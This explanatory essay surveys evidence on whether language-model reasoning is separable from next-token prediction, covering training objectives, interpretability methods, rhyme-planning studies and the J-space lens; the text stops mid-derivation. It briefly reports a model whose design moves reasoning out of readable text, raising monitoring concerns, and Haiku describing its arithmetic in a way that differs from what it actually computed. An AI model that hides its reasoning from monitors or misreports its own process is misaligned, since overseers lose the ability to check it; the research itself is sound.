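# Can reasoning in language models be separated from next-token prediction?

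## What would it mean to separate reasoning from next-token prediction?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction. After some further training, the same models also write working programs and solve mathematical problems that take many steps, which most people would call reasoning.

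The question of whether reasoning can be separated from next-token prediction has at least four readings, and evidence on one often has little bearing on the others. For example, one researcher might look for a circuit for arithmetic inside a network, while another tries to train a network to reason without any text. Both are trying to separate reasoning from prediction, but either could succeed while the other fails.

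### How a prediction gets its score

The sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" will do as an example; *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses its first five words to introduce language models. A typical vocabulary holds on the order of 100,000 tokens, and at each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over all of them. The score depends only on the share that went to the token actually in the text. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of those shares:

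$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it, $\theta$ for the weights and $T$ for the number of tokens scored. With whole words as tokens and some illustrative probabilities, the example comes out like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (−ln P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
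| The capital | of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of | Germany | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The capital of Germany | is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The capital of Germany is | Berlin | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The losses average 2.05. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 7.7, which is the uncertainty of a random choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

This score has no term for truth or validity. If the text had continued with "Munich", assigning "Munich" a high probability would have given a low loss. Most of the loss in this example comes from "capital" and "Germany", which no amount of reasoning could have predicted. Tokens that depend on working something out make up a small part of the average.

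### From base model to reasoning model

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual pipeline as pretraining followed by post-training. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge corpus, which produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Given a multiple-choice question, it may give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, because textbooks do that. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models include this stage. The paper's own midtraining recipe uses hundreds of billions of tokens of material such as code repositories and build logs, with a small share of records of AI agents at work.

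Behavioural tuning covers the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. Instruction tuning comes first as a rule. Developers collect pairs of a request and a good response, and train on them with the same cross-entropy as before, except that only the tokens of the response count. Preference tuning uses a request with two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and widens the gap between the probabilities of the two. Reasoning training aims at multi-step problem solving, and its main form is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model writes its own attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ and training maximises the expected reward:

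$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The reward $r$ might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. No reference text appears in this formula, so next-token prediction is no longer the objective in RL. Distillation, the other form of reasoning training, keeps that objective, since it uses cross-entropy to train a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning texts token by token.

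The order of training stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that developers often skip preference tuning when a program can check the answers. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three RL stages devoted almost entirely to checkable reasoning, followed by a fourth for chat style and instruction following.

The leading models of 2026 combine next-token pretraining with other training, including reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company uses RL after pretraining to train its reasoning models to reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is less specific, describing post-training after pretraining, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists prompts and preference data for RL alongside more than 10 trillion tokens of text. "Just a next-token predictor" therefore describes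 only one stage of such a model's training and the form of its output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says the phrase confuses a training objective with the system that people end up using. The form of the output is also less restrictive than it sounds, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be factored into next-token probabilities. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document one token at a time is statistically equivalent to generating it whole.

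Researchers and commentators disagree about how much the later stages contribute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the source of new capabilities and everything after it as ways of eliciting them. He reports that log-perplexity, which is the loss $L$ above, on OpenAI's own code is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. He acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, drastically raises capabilities without lowering log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi draws the opposite conclusion from the same graph for the years up to late 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart but have similar log-perplexity, so thezvi infers that nearly all the progress between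 them must have come from later training. The held-out dataset is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between models, so the similarity may be partly an artefact. Still, skill at prediction and skill at solving problems do not seem to improve at the same rate.

### What counts as reasoning

Chan and colleagues define reasoning as drawing conclusions from existing information. A narrower definition is more useful for experiments on networks. Under this definition, reasoning is reaching an answer by computing and combining intermediate results that the input does not state. For example, completing "The capital of Germany is" requires one remembered fact, but completing "The capital of the country with the black, red and gold flag is" requires the intermediate result "Germany", which does not appear in the prompt.

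This definition allows a model to write the steps in a chain of thought or compute them in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network during a run. The balance may be shifting toward the latter. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) relays reports that Astra's design, called "recurrent depth", moves part of the reasoning out of readable text. The definition also includes bad reasoning, since a fallacy combines intermediate results too. It leaves open whether a machine can "genuinely" reason, a debate that Chan and colleagues also set aside.

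Their experiment exposes a different gap, the hardest one to close. They gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows logically. In a second version, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann. They built 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the name that had appeared only once, followed by whatever had come after it earlier. Two simple copying circuits, already known from other research, would produce these completions whether or not the conclusion was valid.

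Chan and colleagues conclude that the valid answers are by-products of plausible-sounding continuation. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they did not look inside the 13 models for the copying circuits, and people fall for the same fallacy. One small model did treat the two versions differently, but they count it as support too, because its other answers looked like garbled copies. They are still right that a correct conclusion on its own is weak evidence of reasoning. The definition does not help much either, because "the name that occurred only once" is an intermediate result that the prompt does not state. A good test has to change the logic while keeping the words nearly the same, and check whether the answer follows the logic.

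### Four separations

One can try to separate the objective, which is a way of scoring outputs, from the mechanism, which is whatever the weights compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues by analogy with evolution that the objective does not determine the mechanism. A network trained only on prediction would support this claim if it computed "Germany" from the flag and used it to answer. If a researcher replaced that internal "Germany" with "France", the answer should change to "Paris". The claim would lose support if answers kept following familiar wording wherever wording and logic disagree, as they seem to in the Ann and Sam prompts.

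Researchers can test whether reasoning is separate from behavioural tuning by comparing versions of one model. If a base model reaches the same answers as its reasoning-trained version when sampled often enough, or after a small change to its activations, then the ability was there before the tuning. If researchers can also remove a trained habit, such as refusing dangerous requests, without hurting the model's mathematics, then the ability does not depend on the rest of the tuning either. Contrary evidence would be problems that the tuned model solves and the base model never does in any number of attempts, or edits that cannot change a model's manner without damaging its reasoning.

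This comparison has two problems. The first is that tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which Lin stresses, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. The weights therefore can't be cleanly divided, though different patterns of activity in the same weights might still be separable. The second is what Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound. A base model that gets a problem wrong may lack the ability to solve it, or it may be continuing the text in some way other than answering. In the second case, tuning that only gets the model to answer will look like tuning that taught it to reason. Base models are also less pure than the name suggests, since developers often mix instructions with worked solutions into pretraining data.

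Within a single network, separating reasoning from next-token prediction would mean that reasoning can fail while fluency and memory survive. The idea comes from neurology. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reviews evidence from brain imaging and from people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, that the human brain's language network does not carry out non-linguistic thought. It proposes the same distinction for language models, between formal competence (getting the language right) and functional competence (doing things with it, including reasoning). Evidence for separation in a network would be damage that ruins performance on multi-step problems but spares fluent prediction and the recall of facts. Experiments on the J-space, a small set of internal representations tied to words the model could say, were designed to produce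 such damage. If all damage that ruined multi-step reasoning also harmed fluency or recall to a similar degree, reasoning would not be separable in this sense.

Finally, separating reasoning from next-token prediction as a training method would require a system that learns to reason without ever being trained that way. Reinforcement learning (RL) on top of a pretrained model does not qualify, however well it works, because the attempts it reinforces come from pretraining. *What Broke & Why* points out that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A network with random weights that never produces a correct proof earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Distillation does not qualify either, because it trains a model to predict another model's reasoning. Repeated failure to train reasoners by other means would be evidence against this kind of separation, but could not rule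 it out.

### How researchers look inside a network

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Researchers have four main ways of finding out what these parts do.

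In probing, researchers record a network's activations for many prompts and train a small classifier, often a linear one, to recover some property from them, such as which country the flag belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. The network may not use it, though, so a probe alone can't show what causes the answer.

In ablation, a researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or deletes one direction from the residual stream. If $h$ is the residual stream vector and $d$ is a direction of length 1, deleting $d$ changes $h$ to $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$, and the rest of the network runs on the result. A drop in performance suggests that the missing part mattered, but it may also mean that the edit gave later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

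An activation swap, or activation patching, is more delicate. Chan and colleagues explain it with an experiment on syllogisms. The clean prompt reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the corrupt one has "All Q are C" in the middle, which breaks the chain. The researcher runs both, stores the activations from the clean run, then runs the corrupt prompt again with a single component's value overwritten by its clean counterpart. If this moves the output a long way back towards "C", the component probably carries part of the inference. Repeating the swap for each component gives a map of the circuit. (Chan and colleagues object that such maps usually come from base models alone, and may not hold after tuning.)

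Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to get $d$ is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour, such as checking one's own work, and subtract the average over texts that don't. If adding $d$ makes a model check its work, the direction is enough to trigger the behaviour, but the reasoning itself may happen elsewhere in the model.

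### The logic of dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that impairs one ability and spares another. It can occur even when both abilities use the same machinery, because the damage can lower scores more on the harder task. Suppose a model uses the same machinery for every step of a problem, and an ablation reduces its accuracy on each step from 95 to 80 per cent. Its score on one-step questions falls by the same amount, but its chance of getting five steps in a row right falls from $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ to $0.80^5 \approx 0.33$. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the ablation had damaged a separate reasoning mechanism, even though this model has none.

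Average loss, the usual measure of fluency, can hide damage to reasoning. If one token in a thousand depends on reasoning, and damage halves the probability of that token, the average loss rises by only about 0.0007 nats. Prediction then looks almost unchanged even though the model has become much worse at the tokens that depend on reasoning. A claim that reasoning fell while fluency survived therefore needs support from either comparison tasks of similar difficulty or evidence that random damage of the same size does not have the same effect.

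A double dissociation is stronger evidence. One kind of damage impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of patients who can speak but not sing, and others who can sing but not speak. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, because speaking would have to be both easier and harder than singing.

Even this doesn't prove that there are two separate parts. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice got crossed deficits from graded damage to small neural networks that had no separate modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal makes a language model resemble patients with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting, or Wernicke's, whose speech is fluent but makes little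 sense. Across 13 pairs of such lesions, the Broca's and Wernicke's lesions shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Two impairments that look like opposites in the output therefore came largely from removing the same components. Lesions that produced the intended impairment on one task rarely did so on a second. Before attributing reasoning to a set of components, researchers should at least try the same damage on a different reasoning task.

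## Does the training objective determine what the network computes?

Next-token prediction scores a network only on the probabilities it outputs, not on how it computes them. A network that works out an answer gets the same score as one that has memorised it, provided they output the same probabilities. The objective therefore underdetermines the mechanism, meaning that many different mechanisms would satisfy it equally well.

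Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a version of this argument by analogy with biology. On the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, natural selection acts only on genes. They argue that this view fails because genes have to work together in genomes, and a theory of how genes get copied does not explain that organisation. In the same way, next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a paragraph, but not the learned associations that make the paragraph a sensible answer. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why only one of them knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. (Someone who thinks models are "just" next-token predictors could reply that the training data explains it.)

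They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer adapted it for children. After pretraining, developers similarly adapt language models to answer questions and give advice. This argument depends on the later training, so it doesn't apply to a base model. It is also about what a model is for, which doesn't show how the model works.

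Astral Codex Ten gives a more direct example from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the relevant quantities as helices in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the helices, a method nobody could have deduced from the formula for cross-entropy.

The best reply to the argument is in the same post, which suggests that people learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Even when an objective doesn't specify a mechanism, it determines which mechanisms perform well. Suppose a network has to predict the sums of ten-digit numbers. There are about $10^{20}$ pairs of such numbers, far more than any network could store, but a procedure that adds digits and carries is short. A network of limited size that predicts these sums well must therefore be doing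 something like addition.

A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* supports this reply. If a test can distinguish a model's text from real text, then the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A program that checks sums would be such a test if the model got its sums wrong more often than real authors do. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the improvement, and it does not specify how the better network would work.

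### Same loss, different networks

The underdetermination is easy to see once the loss is split into two parts. For a context $c$, let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token and $q_\theta$ the distribution that the network outputs. The expected loss is then

$$-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log q_\theta(x \mid c) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q_\theta(x \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

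The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself, such as which country follows "The capital of". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from outputting the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when $q_\theta$ equals $p$. The weights $\theta$ affect the loss only through $q_\theta$, so two networks with identical outputs have identical losses, even if they compute those outputs differently. For example, one network could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while another could add and carry. If neither ever made a mistake, the loss on these sums would not distinguish them, but testing them on three-digit sums or examining their internals would.

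In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues tested whether such differences occur in practice. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in hidden words in these sentences, then fitted linear classifiers to the networks' internal representations to see how well these revealed the grammatical symbols behind each sentence.

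Liu and colleagues trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an extra objective, designed to worsen its performance on the grammatical tasks while keeping its loss the same. For comparison, they calculated how well a hypothetical lookup table would do if its only internal representation were the correct list of probabilities.

| Network | Pretraining loss | Grammatical task A | Grammatical task B |
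|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest loss but the worst results, so the small differences in loss can't explain the ranking. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones that had almost the same loss, and networks kept improving on the grammatical tasks after their loss had stopped falling.

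Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm. Even at the lowest possible loss, each random batch of text changes the weights slightly, because the text is still unpredictable. They prove, under some assumptions, that these changes push a network towards "flat" solutions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter networks did better. They also analysed a toy language of matching brackets, where the flattest solution tracks the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets, while other solutions memorise sentences using random features. Several networks could therefore meet the objective equally well, and the training algorithm favoured, in this case, the one with the more general mechanism.

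The experiment is a limited test of reasoning in language models. Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden words from the context on both sides rather than to predict the next token, and recognising grammatical symbols is much simpler than multi-step reasoning. Ties in loss may also matter less for real text, where training a network to the lowest possible loss is currently impractical.

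### How little reasoning shows up in the loss

Two networks don't need identical outputs to have nearly the same loss. Damage to reasoning can leave the mean loss almost unchanged, and so can learning to reason. If one token in 1,000 depends on reasoning, and a network learns to give that token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the mean loss falls by

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{1000} = \frac{2.197}{1000} \approx 0.0022 \text{ nats}$$

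This improvement is about the size of the gap between the two trained networks in the table, which Liu and colleagues treat as almost zero. It lowers perplexity by about 0.2 per cent, but on a problem that requires five such tokens in a row, it raises the chance of getting all five right from 1 in 100,000 to 59 per cent.

A loss curve is therefore a poor measure of reasoning. A model could lower its mean loss by 0.0022 by learning to reason, or by guessing names or punctuation slightly better. This may partly explain why GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 can have similar log-perplexity but very different skills. To find out whether a model has learned to reason from prediction, researchers would have to measure the loss on tokens that depend on reasoning, or test the model on problems instead.

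Training can teach reasoning even though the gain is so small. The token that depends on reasoning keeps moving the weights in the same direction until the network learns to predict it. The unpredictable tokens add noise, but where the network's probabilities already match the text, their updates cancel out on average, however high the entropy is.

### How later tokens train earlier positions

Despite its name, next-token prediction trains the network to compute information at each position that helps predict later tokens as well as the next one. When a prediction at position 50 is wrong, the training algorithm traces part of the error back through the attention heads to what the network computed at position 5, and adjusts the weights accordingly.

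If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights used at position $i$ (all copies are the same), the total gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each position to predict its own next token, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to compute things that will be useful at later positions.

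Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which earlier activations could help with later predictions. In pre-caching, a network computes something because it will probably be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the current token. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current token happens to help later as well. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" networks, which can still read earlier activations, but whose computation at each position is not trained to reduce the loss at later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic network and a normal one, called the myopia gap, indicates how much pre-caching helps.

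They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. The input is a sequence of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and the network usually has to repeat the current number, but with probability $p$ it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the sum is required. Even with $p = 0.01$, when about nine in ten of these sines would never be needed, the normal network computed them in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

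On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. The researchers conclude that small language models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but they found more pre-caching in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

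However, the gap of 0.12 nats may not be small. It is more than 50 times the 0.0022 in the example above, so it could include a large benefit from pre-caching on a few tokens. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little to plan for, and the largest model was small by current standards. Either way, breadcrumbs are compatible with reasoning, because a network can compute an intermediate result and use it at the same position.

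How far ahead a network prepares also seems to depend on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's early computation carries about later tokens. On one task, this information was mainly about the next few tokens. On another, which is easier to solve by working backwards from the end, networks trained only on next-token prediction carried much more information about distant tokens.

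### Beliefs about the whole future

The theory of optimal prediction explains why a network might keep information that is useless for predicting the next token. For example, suppose a source endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a fresh random bit, and a reader starts at an unknown point. Whether the reader sees "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 following "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 following "10". A reader who kept only the next-token probabilities would lose this difference and predict worse one step later.

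Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such information in small transformers. Their sources move between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state $\eta$, a list of the probabilities that the source is in each hidden state, and updates it after every token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

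The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

They trained transformers on next-token prediction and used linear regression to read the ideal beliefs from the activations. For one source, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional residual stream. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

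A source called Random-Random-XOR was a better test of whether networks keep more than next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between belief states inside the network closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). They could recover the beliefs only by combining all the layers, since the last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

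These networks were trained only on next-token prediction, and they inferred something that was not explicit in their input. But the objective did not force them to represent beliefs in this way. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Their own evidence comes only from probing, which can't establish that the network uses these beliefs or how it updates them. The sources were also much simpler than natural language, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

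### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning in a large model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' (2025) study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked these contributions by suppressing or boosting the features in the original model.

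Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it, because the "rabbit" features promoted "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

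This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans much further than one token ahead, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku is also a production model that has had a lot of behavioural tuning, so its planning might come from that tuning rather than from next-token prediction.

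In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) help with this last problem by testing base models as well as tuned ones. The 23 models they tested had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, where a network represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, where that representation influences the words leading up to the later one.

To measure backward planning, the researchers took the second line of a couplet that a model had written, removed its last word and hid the first line. The model had to complete the line without knowing what it should rhyme with. All the models found the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. The researchers also steered the models towards a different rhyme by adding a vector at the end of the first line. For example, Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring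 above" with "where true joy will sing", but after steering towards "-ight" it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Tuned models generally scored higher, but base models also planned, so this kind of planning does not require behavioural tuning. The same method worked on questions, where steering a model from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart" made it write "a" more often than "an" before it reached the noun.

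Some of the steering results may have a simpler explanation than planning. Most models responded only when the researchers steered at the last word of the first line, where the network also represents the word it has just read. The vector may have changed only what the line seemed to end with. Steering at the line break mostly avoids this problem, but it had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The test that hides the first line doesn't depend on steering, so it is better evidence for the smaller models.

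Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter standard and find less planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also influences the words before it. A model that represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" doesn't meet this standard merely by writing "Austin" later, because it would have written "is" next anyway.

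Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made correct answers less likely, and amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had the number but didn't use it in time to choose the right verb.

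When writing couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified the rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that this shaped the rest of the line. Their result conflicts with that of Maar and colleagues, who report backward planning in all their models, including some Qwen-3 models. Different tests may explain the conflict, because a model can favour a rhyming sound without choosing a particular word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also finds that a distinct planning site, like the line break in Haiku, forms only in models of particular sizes and architectures. Simple planning seems to be common in language models, but choosing a word and then writing a whole line to lead up to it may not be.

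### Inference in the service of prediction

A simpler experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is more relevant here than rhyme planning, which is not quite reasoning. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt does not mention Texas, but features for Texas were active and contributed to the answer. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as replacing "Germany" with "France" and looking for "Paris". The two-step route existed alongside a shortcut that led directly to "Austin", so Haiku was both reasoning and remembering.

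These results refute the claim that a language model looks only one token ahead, and the stronger claim that a system trained on prediction can only repeat familiar word sequences. The features for Texas helped to predict "Austin", and the feature for "accountant" helped to predict "an". In both cases the model predicted the next token by working out something unstated, so it doesn't follow, as some people conclude, that the model isn't "really" predicting.

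Lindsey and colleagues found an especially clear case in Haiku's arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a list of scientific references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, and the next token should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

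A person predicting the year in that citation would also have to add, and a network that learned to add would lower its loss on every such list. Next-token prediction therefore plausibly produced the feature, though this is not proven, because nobody compared Haiku with a version trained some other way. A mechanism can be distinct from the training objective and still depend on what the objective favoured. If prediction did shape these mechanisms, they may work less well where the correct answer is improbable text.

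Haiku's account of its own arithmetic is consistent with this. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but its features had computed the sum differently. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data and learned to do them by a separate process. The schoolbook explanation is a good prediction of what a person would write, whether or not it describes how the model got the answer.

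## Can reasoning be switched off while fluent prediction continues?

Lindsey and colleagues redirected one of Haiku's answers by replacing Texas with California, but a single replacement is little evidence of how the rest of the network is organised. If intermediate results generally depend on shared machinery that fluent writing doesn't need, damaging that machinery should stop a model from reasoning but leave it able to write normal text.

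Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems outside awareness, but a little information enters a shared workspace where every system can use it and people can put it into words. The researchers therefore looked for representations of words that a model could say if someone asked. They then tested whether the model also used these representations for steps it never wrote down. (They take no position on whether models experience anything.)

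### Finding the words a model could say

In the last layer of a transformer, multiplying the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the middle layers, but it often produces nonsense in the earlier of these because the network represents concepts differently there. The newer Jacobian lens corrects for this difference by measuring how a middle layer affects the final one.

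Suppose a researcher adds a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final layer at the same or a later position $t'$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the effect of one number in the middle layer on one number in the final layer.

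A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is active, and whatever the model happens to be doing with the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 short texts resembling pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

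Including later positions matters, because a concept may affect a word that comes much later. The lens then applies the usual last steps of the network:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. For example, the "spider" vector is the direction in layer $\ell$ that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later.

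There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so almost any activation is a sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways. To define the J-space, the researchers allow only a few vectors $v_i$ with positive weights:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. The closest approximation of this kind is the activation's J-space component, which accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

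Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. It therefore can't be removed by cutting out a block of neurons, and any separation it reveals is between patterns of activity.

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, it often gives concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output, and after that it gives the next token. It predicts the next token less well than the logit lens or the tuned lens, which is trained to match a model's final output, but its directions better reveal how the model arrives at that token. On a prompt whose unstated step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" without first giving "Mars". Removing the Jacobian lens's directions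 also changed answers to multi-step questions about twice as much as removing those of the other two lenses.

### Replacing an intermediate result

Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears nowhere in the text, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, read off how much of each the activation contains, and swapped the two amounts:

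$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

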